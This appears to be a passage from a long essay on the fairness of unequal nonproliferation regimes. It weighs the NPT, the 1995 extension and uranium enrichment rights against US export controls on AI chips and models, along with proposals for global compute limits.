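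The rivalry with China and the danger of spreading powerful AI support different policies. The United States can embargo a rival without appealing to a universal norm, so it can restrict China's access to chips without restricting its own. But rivalry does not justify a quota for India, which is not a rival, except as a way to stop chips from leaking to China. The claim that powerful AI is too dangerous to spread could justify limits on India, but then officials must explain why American companies need no similar limits. They cannot consistently cite proliferation to limit India and rivalry with China to exempt American companies.

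### When the denied good has many uses

A shortage of AI chips affects any organisation that wants to run AI on its own equipment, whereas the Bangalore Cray would have served one institute. Suppliers also cannot confine the harm to weapons programmes by wording a control list narrowly, as the NSG tries to do. Goswami contrasts uranium enrichment, which has few civilian uses, with semiconductors, which nearly every industry needs.

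PARAM, India's favourite precedent, is less reassuring for AI than its supporters think. Arun, an Indian columnist, cites it as a model for how India should respond to restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos. C-DAC got round the earlier controls by linking large numbers of ordinary processors, but AI data centres already link processors in this way, and the processors they use are now restricted. India's public AI programme relies on more than 38,000 graphics processors, and the country depends heavily on foreign chip technology, according to Business Today's *India's AI dream runs on a stack it does not control* (2026).

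The precedent is more useful for AI models. Good engineers can make a model more efficient and can study published research and open-weight models. In *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, Sherman (2026) finds that export controls have historically worked far worse on software and data than on physical goods.

Takshashila Institution's *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (2026) says export controls have kept the Chinese chipmaker SMIC about two generations behind Taiwan's TSMC but have only partly held back Chinese AI. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) credits better algorithms for China's continued progress and also reports widespread smuggling. China can pay for a domestic chip industry and has a huge market for its products. Most other countries lack these advantages, so broad chip controls could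 do the most lasting damage to countries they weren't aimed at.

The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* offers several arguments that such restrictions are unjust. One, drawn from the philosopher Aaron James, is that world trade is a cooperative practice whose rules should give every participant a fair gain. This argument is stronger for India than for China's military, because fair trade doesn't require anyone to help an adversary arm. Another argument is that the controls are coercive. This is more convincing when a country has nowhere else to buy similar chips and must accept the supplier's terms than when it can switch to another supplier.

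Another reply in the article is that an American lead gives developers time to make AI safe before competition forces them to hurry. That would benefit everyone, including the countries refused chips, but only if the leading companies used the time for safety. A buyer in Nairobi has no way to make them do so.

### Rules for other countries' companies

The "foreign direct product" rule extends the American chip controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. A Taiwanese factory may therefore need an American licence to supply a Chinese customer, even if no American company takes part in the sale.

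Defenders can say that Washington's chip rule is still a condition on American goods, because a company that buys American chipmaking tools accepts their terms and can use other tools if it dislikes the terms. The NSG's rules on passing goods to another country are similar, but under them the buyer's government gives its promise before the sale, so it knows what it is agreeing to. Washington applied its chip rule to factories that had already installed the tools and could not easily replace them. The rule also covers the factories' products, which the United States never owned or sold.

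"Declining to sell" is therefore a fair description of US export controls when they stop Nvidia from shipping a chip from California, but not when they stop a Taiwanese company from shipping its own. The old French complaint about re-export licences is stronger in the Taiwanese case, because the French company was at least reselling something American.

The Netherlands is an intermediate case. After pressure from Washington, its government restricts exports of ASML's chipmaking machines under Dutch law. Dutch voters can hold their ministers responsible for that decision, which makes it more legitimate than an order from abroad. But Chatham House notes that the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan all have to plan around an American policy that keeps changing. A state that gives up sales to support a common embargo has good reason to object if Washington then lets Nvidia sell to the same rival for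 a fee.

If the American rules did not apply abroad, a Chinese company could have a foreign factory make the chips that American firms may not sell it. That risk is a good reason to seek other governments' agreement, as CoCom did, but a weaker reason to bypass them, especially when the third country faces no similar threat from the buyer.

### China as a supplier

China also withholds goods. Goswami describes how it cut off rare earth exports to Japan in 2010 during a dispute over islands, and later restricted gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors. Its draft controls of October 2026 would add some AI technologies. If Beijing defends these restrictions as a seller's choice, it cannot also say that the United States wrongs China merely by refusing to sell it chips.

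The complaint about civilian harm also applies to China's restrictions on metal exports. The metals go into weapons but also into solar panels and ordinary electronics, and a foreign manufacturer may be unable to replace them quickly. China also did not give its customers a vote on the restrictions. The embargo on Japan is particularly hard to defend, because a dispute over islands has no bearing on whether a Japanese factory would misuse rare earths.

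China has objected to American rules that bind other countries' companies. Its objection was stronger before October 2025, when it announced that foreign companies would need Chinese licences to export some goods made abroad with even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Washington objected to that rule, although it claimed a similar power over companies in third countries. China suspended the rule a month after announcing it, as part of a trade truce with the United States.

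Goswami concludes that most major economies now both impose controls and suffer from them, so each has some reason for restraint. Countries that control no essential material or machine don't have that protection. Japan responded to the 2010 embargo by finding new suppliers and developing recycling, which took a decade and a lot of money. A poorer country that loses access to American chips or Chinese metals has nothing comparable to withhold in return, and it is excluded from the talks where the two powers settle their differences.

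## The reply that catastrophe outweighs unfairness

A defender of unequal rules can grant most of the complaints against them and still think the rules are right. A nuclear war could kill millions or even billions of people. Compared with that, it may not matter much whether Brazil and France have the same rights.

### Ford's argument

Christopher Ford, the former American negotiator, gave a blunt version of this reply in 2011. He begins by pointing out that states with a military advantage have usually tried to keep it to themselves. The Byzantine emperors guarded the recipe for Greek fire, an early incendiary weapon, and Norse settlers in North America refused to let the local people have iron swords. Ford thinks the moral complaint about this is modern. Others wanted these weapons too, but as far as he knows, Frankish and Persian diplomats did not complain that the Byzantine secret was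 unfair.

Critics can answer that nuclear weapons are a special case because they are so powerful. Ford replies that this power makes fairness irrelevant. Earlier weapons could not destroy humanity, and in his view questions about the survival of civilisation "utterly swamp" the "playground morality" of haves and have-nots. He calls an unequal arrangement "a perfectly good solution" if it prevents such a disaster, whereas giving the bomb to more countries for the sake of equality would solve nothing.

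Ford also poses a dilemma for the many critics who say that nuclear weapons give their owners an unfair advantage, but also that the owners can safely give them up because they have no real use. If the weapons are useless, a country loses little by going without them, but if they are decisive, abolishing them may be hard, and for good reason.

This is a fair objection to anyone who makes both claims without qualification. But a weapon may be useful only while the other side lacks it. A nuclear threat may frighten a country that has no bomb, while two nuclear rivals might be no worse off if both disarmed. In that case the bomb gives its owner an unfair advantage, and everyone could still do without it. The second half of the dilemma doesn't help Ford much either, because a state's reason for keeping an advantage doesn't give others a reason to accept it.

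Ford's main argument is stronger, but it justifies less than he claims. He calls the unfair distribution of nuclear weapons "essentially irrelevant", but he only needs to show that safety outweighs fairness when the two conflict, and often they don't. For example, inspectors could visit civilian reactors in France as often as those in Brazil without making nuclear war more likely. The argument may therefore justify a ban on new arsenals, but it does not justify exempting the five recognised nuclear-weapon states from ordinary inspections. It also does not justify the fee on Nvidia's chip sales to China.

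### Nye's conditions

The political scientist Joseph Nye, who was in charge of nonproliferation policy in the Carter administration, asked more of the nuclear powers. He defended the treaty in a 1985 essay called *NPT: The Logic of Inequality*, and in a column for the Taipei Times (2005) he listed conditions under which countries might accept unequal possession if they judged it impartially and by its consequences:

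- The owners keep nuclear weapons only for self-defence.
- They take special steps to make nuclear war less likely.
- The weapons help to preserve the independence of all states, and the owners do not use them to build empires.
- The owners reduce their arsenals as political conditions permit.

In *Nuclear Proliferation and Nuclear Entitlement*, the philosopher Steven Lee (1995) connects Nye's reasoning to John Rawls's question of what rules people would choose if they did not know their place in society. A government that did not know whether it would govern France or Brazil might well prefer an unequal treaty to a world with thirty nuclear arsenals.

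Nye's 2005 claim that the NPT came close to meeting his conditions is much harder to believe now. Nye (2023) notes in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* that Russia had seized Ukrainian territory and used nuclear threats to try to deter Western governments from responding, which is hard to reconcile with the first and third conditions. The number of warheads available for use has also been rising for years, contrary to the fourth.

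Nye continued to support the treaty. In a 2025 Jordan Times column, *Will we see more nuclear proliferation?*, he argued that most states accept some inequality because the alternative, "anarchic equality", is more dangerous. This may be true, but it is a weaker defence than the one he gave in 2005. Unlike the four conditions, it gives non-nuclear states very little to demand of the five, because the nuclear powers could behave quite badly and still be preferable to anarchy.

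### What states may do to stop others

Even if the spread of nuclear weapons is dangerous, it does not follow that states may do anything to prevent it. Steven Lee separates three questions: whether proliferation makes the world more dangerous, whether a state may acquire the bomb, and what others may do to stop it. A government could bomb a reactor, cut off trade, refuse to export centrifuges or promise to defend a nervous neighbour. Each might slow proliferation, but bombing needs a far stronger justification than refusing to trade.

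Suppliers often say they may refuse to sell what is theirs. Lee points out that members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group usually do not own the technology. It belongs to a private company, and the government is stopping that company from selling it. The US government does the same when it stops Nvidia or Anthropic from serving a foreign customer. It therefore needs a reason good enough to justify interfering with the seller, and a real danger of catastrophe would be one.

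Lee also notes that ineffective measures need moral evaluation as much as successful ones do. A control that fails to stop a weapons programme may still deprive a hospital of equipment, and nobody can then justify that loss by saying it prevented a war.

A gentler method is to remove a state's reason for wanting the bomb. Lee considers "pariah states", which are so isolated that they may want nuclear weapons to protect themselves against a conventional invasion. He thinks other governments may generally offer the security guarantees that such a state needs to survive. If they refuse to protect it and insist that it go without nuclear weapons, they are asking it to bear most of the burden of everyone's safety.

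Iran's experience in the 1980s shows how heavy that burden can be. Doyle (2010), in *Kantian nonideal theory and nuclear proliferation*, recounts that Iraq attacked Iran with chemical weapons and the UN Security Council remained silent. In 1988 the Iranian politician Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani said the war had shown that moral teachings were not very effective once fighting became serious. Doyle argues that a state like Iran may acquire nuclear weapons under strict conditions, even though the NPT forbids it. The neighbours' objection to living with the risk still stands, but when Ford weighs catastrophe against unfairness, he leaves out the catastrophe feared by a state that believes it could be destroyed.

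### Do more weapons mean more risk?

Ford's reply depends on the assumptions that each new nuclear state adds to the danger and that the danger from the existing nuclear states is either tolerable or unavoidable.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz rejected the claim that the spread of nuclear weapons makes catastrophe more likely. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) concluded that a slow spread was "more to be welcomed than feared". He argued that leaders go to war when they expect an easy victory or misjudge the enemy's strength, and that nuclear weapons make both mistakes less likely because anyone can see what a few warheads would do to a city. In his view, a country that can deter attack also has less need to conquer territory for security. Waltz wanted the spread to be gradual so that governments would have time to get used to the weapons and the limits they impose.

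Waltz scorned the idea that new owners of nuclear weapons would be less responsible than the old ones, and accused many Western writers of looking at the third world "in the once familiar imperial manner". Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya were the usual examples of rulers too irrational to have the bomb. Waltz observed that both became cautious when foreign retaliation might have cost them power. People had also expected the worst of a nuclear-armed China, and he thought events had proved them wrong. If Waltz is right, unequal nuclear rules are unfair and don't make anyone safer.

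Nye objected in a 2025 column that this view assumes away much the same dangers that Bass sees in South Asia, along with civil wars and territorial grievances. Waltz answered some of this. He asked, for example, whom the factions in a civil war would aim a nuclear weapon at. But his answers have to hold in every nuclear state and every crisis.

Waltz and Scott Sagan later debated the question at book length in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, where Sagan argued that more "will be worse". Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) considers the debate lopsided, since a single failure of deterrence would prove Sagan's point, whereas Waltz's theory can never afford one.

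That leaves out any wars that nuclear weapons prevent, which should count in Waltz's favour. Bass suggests that some people might accept a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war to avoid a 99 per cent chance of a conventional attack. No sensible person would accept a 50 per cent chance of the first to avoid a 50 per cent chance of the second. A 20 per cent chance of nuclear war against a 60 per cent chance of conventional attack is harder to judge. Bass cites a rule from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who would choose the policy most likely to avoid the worst disaster, unless it raised the chance of a lesser disaster by significantly more than it lowered the chance of the worst one. Nobody knows the real probabilities, so Waltz was proposing a large bet on a theory. The first assumption is probably right for most countries that might seek the bomb.

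Waltz's argument is even weaker for AI. Deterrence works on a leader who has a country to lose and knows the victim can identify the attacker. It does not prevent laboratory accidents, and it works badly against anonymous hackers.

### The danger from the present holders

The second assumption is more doubtful. Nye wrote in the Taipei Times that third parties may reject the risks that a North Korean or Iranian bomb would impose on them, but Brazilians and Kenyans can object to American and Russian bombs on the same grounds.

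Ford's concern with human survival is a reason to stop new states from getting the bomb, but it is an even better reason to shrink the two largest arsenals. The United States and Russia own most of the world's warheads and are much better able to threaten civilisation as a whole. Waltz remarked that if relatively weak states used their nuclear weapons, "the world will not end". A small arsenal could still kill millions of people, and a regional war might draw in larger powers.

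Ford concedes that the moral critique may bear on whether anyone should have nuclear weapons, but he says this is a question about danger and has nothing to do with fairness. Danger and fairness are hard to separate, though. A government that treats danger as decisive when Iran causes it, but accepts it as unavoidable when the United States does, is treating similar risks differently and has to explain why.

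One answer is that the established powers needed their weapons in an emergency. Bass points out that this justification lasts only as long as the emergency, and the United States still has its arsenal even though the Nazi and Soviet threats are gone.

Nye answers that some of the risk is unavoidable. Nobody can abolish the knowledge of how to build a bomb, and nine governments with very different ideologies would have to disarm together. He also thought that secretive dictatorships would be the most likely to cheat successfully. These are good reasons not to disarm suddenly or alone, but they don't justify keeping risks that a nuclear power could reduce by itself, such as the risk from a policy of launching its missiles on a warning that might be false. Nye himself thought governments had a duty to lower the risk.

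Jonathan Schell, who campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons, thought countries could not keep them and also stop others from getting them. Foreign Policy In Focus quotes him calling this "an absolutely unworkable proposition". If he was right, the exemption would make the catastrophe more likely, so Ford's own standard counts against it.

The risk that the leaders pose is harder to call unavoidable in AI than in nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers already had their weapons when governments negotiated the NPT, but the AI systems that worry people most do not yet exist, and a company can decide not to train one. The usual objection is that a competitor would train it instead.

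### A worked example

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the argument. Suppose that one leading AI developer has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a catastrophe, that ten followers have a 0.1 per cent chance each, and that these risks are independent. The chance that none of the eleven causes a catastrophe in a given year is 0.98 × 0.999¹⁰, or about 97 per cent, so the total risk is about 3 per cent. The table compares this with a case in which each follower's risk is five times as high.

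| Illustrative yearly risk of catastrophe | Followers at 0.1% each | Followers at 0.5% each |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone continues | 3.0% | 6.8% |
| The followers stop | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| The leader stops | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| The leader stops, and one follower takes over its position and its 2% risk | 2.9% | 6.3% |

More developers mean more risk in both cases, as Ford assumes. But when each follower's risk is 0.1 per cent, stopping the one leader reduces the risk more than stopping all ten followers. Stopping the followers does as much good only once each one's risk reaches about 0.2 per cent. A leader that wants to restrict everyone else therefore has to show both that the spread of the technology is dangerous and that the others together are more dangerous than it is.

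The leader's best answer, in the last row, is that stopping alone achieves almost nothing if another company takes its place. This is a good argument against one-sided restraint, but not against a rule that binds both the leader and the followers.

Nobody can measure these probabilities, and the leader has an interest in rating its own risk low and everyone else's high. Nye wrote that nonproliferation is not hypocritical if it rests on "an impartial and realistic estimation of risks", but a leader's estimate of its own safety is not impartial.

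The risks also change over time. A constant risk of 2 per cent a year would come to about 18 per cent over a decade, but Nye warns against treating the years like separate coin flips. The Cuban missile crisis frightened leaders in 1962 and so made nuclear war less likely in 1963. AI developers might learn from a close call too, or they might take several quiet years as proof that their methods are safe. The developers' risks are also not independent of each other, because a follower that copies the leader's model may copy its faults.

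### Misuse by many and accidents at the frontier

The kind of catastrophe one fears determines which column of the table is closer to the truth. If the fear is that someone will use AI to attack a power grid or make a nerve agent, every additional user adds a little risk, and a careful leader may well be safer than ten careless followers. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that a system that helps scientists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Once a developer has released a model openly, anyone can cheaply remove its safeguards with some further training. This is a reasonable case for limiting who gets the most dangerous capabilities, but it applies to users in the United States as much as to users in India.

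If a new model behaves in ways its developer did not intend and cannot stop, such an accident will probably happen first at a company with the most capable models. Keeping the model from an Indian bank does nothing to prevent the accident, and denying chips to a country that is years behind does very little. Officials who cite the danger of losing control of AI therefore have a good argument for limiting their own leading companies but a poor one for limiting most foreigners.

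The leading state might also misuse its advantage. Restrictions on everyone else increase this danger because they leave other countries less able to resist.

### What a head start buys

The best argument for exempting the leader is one reported in The Cairo Review, that a lead gives developers time to make AI safe. In the worked example, with each follower's risk at 0.1 per cent, stopping the followers leaves a risk of 2 per cent. If the leader then used its lead to halve its own risk, the total would fall to 1 per cent, which is as good as stopping the leader instead. But if the leader felt secure and took on more ambitious projects that raised its own risk to 3 per cent, the total would be the same as before the ten followers stopped.

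*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) accepts that export controls give the controlling country some time, but questions what the country will do with it, mentioning extending its lead and winning more of the market. The US government's declared aim of dominance in AI suggests that it has such uses in mind too. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos put the time to better use, for repairing software, but no rule required it.

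A state that asks others to wait could commit to making its leading companies spend a fixed part of their lead on safety testing, and to letting inspectors from the waiting countries check that they do.

Some nonproliferation strategies for AI depend less on trust in the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang propose keeping AI chips and the weights of dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. This part of the plan addresses misuse by many users, where the case for restriction is strongest. They expect the great powers to deter any rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, rather than trust one leader to be careful. This puts some pressure on the leader, but it mainly protects states strong enough to carry out the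 threat, and a weaker state such as Kenya would still have to hope that the others behaved sensibly.

### Is nonproliferation the wrong model?

The catastrophe argument also needs controls that work, and many critics doubt that nuclear-style controls can work for AI. The AI Frontiers article first argues that people can use AI far more widely than nuclear power, which supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI also has no ingredient as easy to withhold as the plutonium or enriched uranium needed for a bomb. Advanced chips come closest, but smuggling and better algorithms weaken controls on them. Finally, even one old-fashioned bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

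Klyman and Piliero are more hopeful about chips, arguing that governments can limit who builds the most advanced models because few countries can make the necessary processors. Once a model exists, they think it is next to impossible to stop it from spreading or to rule out misuse. Nuclear reactors can run on fuel that is unsuitable for bombs, so a country can have nuclear power without the most dangerous facilities, but there is no comparable way to restrict AI models to peaceful use. Private companies also dominate the field, producing 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 while governments produced two.

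If these critics are right, a control may keep a model from a law-abiding hospital but not from a criminal. The hospital would then suffer the unfairness without the gain in safety that was supposed to justify it. AI also gains value gradually, so an AI rule has to pick some level of capability, whereas the NPT could draw its line at exploding a nuclear device. Those behind the leaders will reach the chosen level within months or years. A short delay that protects people while they prepare is therefore easier to defend than a permanent division between those who may have a model and those who may not.

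The critics do not show that such delays are worthless, and parts of their case are out of date. The AI Frontiers article said in 2025 that it was uncertain whether AI would help unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction. It also said that AI was "not a weapon at all", but it can matter who gets a model first even if the model is not a weapon. Less than a year after the article appeared, Anthropic held Mythos back.

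The article recommends that governments instead adapt existing bodies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, and agree on standards for particular uses. Klyman and Piliero favour agreements about conduct. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union had to notify each other of dangerous naval manoeuvres. They suggest countries could similarly report serious AI incidents or the start of a large training run. Most such rules apply to all parties alike, so they avoid the charge of a double standard. But a company could report a training run and then go ahead with it, so notification alone would do little to prevent an accident with the most advanced AI systems.

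### Limits that bind the leaders too

Some proposals would also stop the leaders. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The magazine Reason wrote in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Congress has not passed it.

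If it did, critics could no longer accuse the United States of asking only other countries for restraint. But an American law could not by itself stop a Chinese developer from taking the lead, which is the problem in the last row of the table. Congress could also repeal the law at any time, so other countries would have little assurance that the restraint would last.

An international agreement could deal with both problems. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes the controls it would need, which the paper calls a "Compute Pause Button". The agreement would limit the number of calculations anyone could use to train a model. The paper notes that regulatory proposals often cite 10²⁵, or ten trillion trillion, as an initial limit. Tamper-proof features in the chips would block larger training runs. A global registry would record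 who owned the chips, and auditors would check the records of how the owners used them.

Al Ramiah and colleagues chose a limit on calculations because it is easy to measure and applies before anyone has built a dangerous model. Tests of a finished model can miss dangers that nobody thought to look for. But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer calculations, so a fixed ceiling would soon be out of date. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts revise it regularly, partly by tracking how much computation a given level of performance requires. They admit that some of the hardware is not ready.

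A limit on every developer can be safer than a limit on followers alone. In the worked example with followers at 0.1 per cent, halving every developer's risk would reduce the total from 3.0 to 1.5 per cent, while stopping only the followers would reduce it to 2.0. With followers at 0.5 per cent, halving every developer's risk would leave about 3.4 per cent, and stopping only the followers would be safer. Whether equal treatment is safer therefore depends on the followers' risk, and governments can't assume that it is less safe.

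A ceiling that applied equally to American, Chinese and Indian developers would answer the complaint about unequal rules and most of the charge of hypocrisy. Auditors would also visit the leaders in AI, which would make it harder for them to break their side of the bargain unnoticed than it has been for the nuclear powers under the NPT.

Other complaints would remain. Somebody has to choose the experts who set the ceiling, and countries without a seat on the panel would have to accept its decisions. Al Ramiah and colleagues allow for "authorized actors" who could run computing clusters above the threshold, and these actors could become a new privileged group. They also propose enforcing the pause partly through export controls and limits on chip production, which would leave much power with the few countries that make advanced chips. Every country, including those that had done nothing to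 create the danger, would lose the civilian benefits of more capable models.

Models that already exist pose the most awkward problem. If governments set the ceiling below what the leading companies have already built, those companies could keep models that nobody else may build, much like the nuclear states under the NPT's 1967 cut-off date. Governments could require the companies to stop using those models, or to offer them to customers in every member country on the same terms. The leaders would probably resist both, but without one of these requirements, the followers would be right to say that the rule treated everyone equally only after the leaders had built their models.

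## The reply that states consented and were compensated

Ford's argument would justify unequal rules even if nobody had agreed to them. Defenders of the NPT also have a milder answer, which is that nearly every state in the world joined the treaty voluntarily, may leave on three months' notice, and got something in return for its promise. Someone who signs a contract knowing its terms can't usually complain later that the other side got more out of it. This answer needs both consent and compensation, because people can freely accept a bad deal and can also be compensated for something they never agreed to give up.

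### Consent under protest

Tanzania stayed out of the treaty until 1991. According to the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Verbatim Record of the 18th Meeting* (1995), its delegate later explained that it had never wanted a bomb and had held back because the treaty was discriminatory. It still considered the treaty discriminatory when it joined. Tanzania's consent was real, since it knew the terms and had refused them for two decades, but this proves only that it came to prefer membership to staying outside. States that joined later had even less to gain from holding out, because from 1992 the main suppliers would sell a reactor only to a buyer that opened all its nuclear activities to inspection.

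The 1995 decision to extend the treaty indefinitely is a harder test of the claim that states consented. *A subtle call to greatness* (Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, 2025) describes how the United States won that decision. Only 84 of the 140 parties had attended the previous conference, in 1990. The text seemed to require a majority of all parties, not just of those attending, and American officials expected most of the absent states to support them. The officials got the conference moved from Geneva to New York, where more small states had diplomats. Several Pacific microstates joined the treaty in time to take part, and the US Department of Energy paid to fly in a representative of Palau.

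The United States also put pressure on opponents. President Clinton sent "tough messages" to Egypt and Mexico, and just before the conference his secretary of state pointed out that an American aid package had saved Mexico's economy from collapse. Venezuela had wanted an extension of only five years. When its government dropped its opposition, its ambassador resigned in protest and blamed outside pressure. American officials maintained that the treaty would continue even if the conference failed to agree, which left opponents with little to gain by refusing.

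Christopher Westdal, the Canadian ambassador, agreed that powerful countries had applied pressure but called the idea that it decided the outcome "simplistic, unduly cynical, and simply wrong". Canada led the campaign for indefinite extension, so Westdal was not neutral. Still, some governments had good reasons of their own to support it, and pressure on a government doesn't prove that it would otherwise have chosen differently. Bangladesh told the conference that the treaty served its national security, and that making it permanent would make the nuclear powers' obligations permanent too. A South African delegate asked what a country should do if its own interests led it to the position the United States wanted it to take.

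A majority of parties also appears to have supported indefinite extension. The 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference received three proposals by its deadline. Canada submitted the one for indefinite extension on behalf of 103 states, and eight more joined later, bringing the total to 111 of the treaty's 178 parties. Indonesia's rival proposal, for renewable periods of 25 years, attracted 14 sponsors in all.

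The parties never voted on these proposals. They could not agree on a voting procedure, so the conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, asked them to agree by consensus that a majority supported indefinite extension, as the Acronym Institute explains. *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension*, by Rauf and Johnson, reports that 174 parties approved the package this way. Some did so unhappily. Tanzania spoke of its "understandable reluctance", and the Philippines thought the price "a bit high". Iraq said it would have voted against the extension and complained of "the tyranny of the majority". Libya opposed any extension.

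Iraq and Libya had nevertheless joined a treaty that let a majority decide how long it would last. An open vote would almost certainly have produced the same result, but a secret ballot would have been a better test, because a government worried about its next American loan could have voted as it liked.

International law treats an agreement as void if a state signed it under a threat of force, but not if a lender hinted that cooperation would affect future lending. The 1995 extension is therefore binding, but it is weak evidence that the terms are fair, because the states with most to lose from American displeasure were the least free to object. Their support also helped to bind everyone else.

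In a more generous reading, Belize's delegate described the nuclear powers as trustees of global security and said that the other states could revoke the trust if the trustees broke its terms. The treaty gives them no way to do this. Since 1995, its members have been able to change it only by amendment, which any of the five nuclear-weapon states can block, or to leave it one at a time.

A state can legally leave the treaty, but it would lose the inspections agreement that suppliers require, and its neighbours would suspect it of wanting a bomb. The United States and Israel bombed Iran while it was still a member, so a government in Iran's position also has to consider what might happen if it withdrew. The neighbours' suspicion is often reasonable, because they gave up their own weapons partly in reliance on the state's promise to do the same. But when leaving has such serious consequences,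 a state's continued membership is weak evidence that it still thinks the terms are fair.

### What the promise bought

A state that gives up nuclear weapons gets neighbours that have given them up as well. This is probably the treaty's greatest benefit for most members, and they would want it even if no country had promised them help with civilian nuclear power.

The five nuclear-weapon states can't claim to have made the sacrifice behind this security, though. Brazil is safer because Argentina has no bomb, and Argentina bears the burden of going without one. The nuclear-weapon states contributed a treaty that let both countries make the same promise, with inspectors to check that each kept it. That is valuable, but it doesn't explain why the nuclear-weapon states should be exempt from the promise.

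Not every region gets this benefit. Lebanon complained in 1995 that it had joined the treaty while Israel remained outside with nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995* concludes that the treaty could not have been extended without a vote unless the conference had also endorsed a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The Arab states had in effect asked for the same benefit that Brazil and Argentina already had, and they still have not received it.

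Members were also supposed to get peaceful nuclear technology under Article IV. That article obliges states to "facilitate" exchanges, which is too vague to entitle anyone to a particular reactor. Tannenwald points out that the IAEA's two tasks conflict, since promoting nuclear energy means spreading technology and preventing proliferation means withholding some of it. In 1995 Indonesia objected that export controls set outside the treaty were eroding members' right of access.

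The suppliers' 2008 exemption for India further reduced the value of this benefit, because a state outside the treaty could now buy reactors too. The other benefit was the promise of disarmament, which the nuclear powers have kept badly.

### Who may enrich uranium

The longest-running dispute over Article IV concerns enrichment. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the type that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with about 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and a bomb typically uses uranium with about 90 per cent. The same centrifuges can produce both, so even a country that does not want a bomb is much closer to having one if it has an enrichment plant than if it buys its fuel.

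When Tannenwald wrote in 2013, the only non-nuclear-weapon members of the treaty with enrichment plants were Germany, the Netherlands, Brazil, Argentina, Japan and Iran. Japan was also the only one that reprocessed spent fuel, which yields plutonium. Many arms-control experts wanted to keep the list short. Governments that were not on it saw this as a demand to give up something more, after they had already given up nuclear weapons under the treaty.

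The experts' answer was a fuel bank, an international reserve that countries without enrichment plants could buy from if foreign suppliers cut them off for political reasons. These countries would then have less need to build their own plants. When the IAEA's board approved such a reserve in December 2010, Iran's ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, called the plan "nuclear apartheid," arguing that it would infringe on states' own fuel production.

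This was wrong about the bank itself, because the IAEA does not require the bank's customers to give up enrichment. The bank opened in Kazakhstan in 2017 and had its stock of fuel by the end of 2019. Soltanieh was more persuasive about where the idea might lead, since suppliers can cite the bank as a reason why no other country needs an enrichment plant.

In its 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates permanently gave up enrichment and reprocessing, which was more than any fuel bank required. Supporters called the deal the "gold standard" for nuclear trade. It is one of the best examples of compensated consent in the nuclear record. The Emirates had other possible suppliers, and they now have four working reactors built by South Korean companies. They also secured the right to ask for new terms if the United States gave another Middle Eastern state a better deal.

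On 22 July 2026 the United States signed a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia that could allow enrichment on Saudi soil, depending on a two-year joint study (Kim 2026, *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case for South Korean Uranium*). The next day President Trump said that Saudi Arabia must first establish relations with Israel by joining the Abraham Accords. Those relations would be a diplomatic success, but they have little to do with whether Saudi centrifuges would be safe. If the deal survives and the study favours enrichment, the Emirates will have accepted a stricter rule than Saudi Arabia, which held out.

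South Korea has the clearest grievance. It exports reactors and wants to supply their fuel too. In the talks that led to its 2015 agreement with Washington, it asked for advance permission to enrich and reprocess but did not get it. Hahm Chaibong, who led a policy institute in Seoul, attributed the American position to mistrust and said it was unfair to treat South Koreans as if they "might be like the North Koreans".

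The US and South Korean presidents agreed in October 2025 to expand South Korea's rights, and formal talks on carrying out their summit agreements began on 2 June 2026, according to Park (2026), in *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines as Seoul steps up peninsula*. By mid-July the talks on enrichment were going more slowly than expected, the South Korean news agency Newspim reported. The Saudi agreement followed, and the Korea Times' *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) argued that it had exposed an inconsistency in American policy.

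There are reasons to hesitate about allowing enrichment in South Korea, including its undeclared nuclear experiments and the temptation to build a bomb when a neighbour has one. But it is strange to relax the rule for Saudi Arabia, whose crown prince said in 2018 that the kingdom would quickly follow if Iran developed a bomb. If a study can settle whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia is acceptable, South Korea could fairly ask for one too.

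Commercial interests also complicate the American position. In late October an American official in Seoul said that Korean companies were almost mandatory partners in expanding nuclear power. The official also said that the United States had put about $3 billion into enrichment to supply reactors at home and abroad (Park, 2026, *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*). A country that sells enriched uranium has a financial reason to discourage other countries from enriching their own, whatever it thinks about proliferation.

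### The offer that Moscow refused

In 1946, when it was the only country with the bomb, the United States proposed a bargain to the United Nations that was, on paper, much more equal than the NPT. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled the raw materials and run all dangerous nuclear activities itself, and no country would have kept a bomb.

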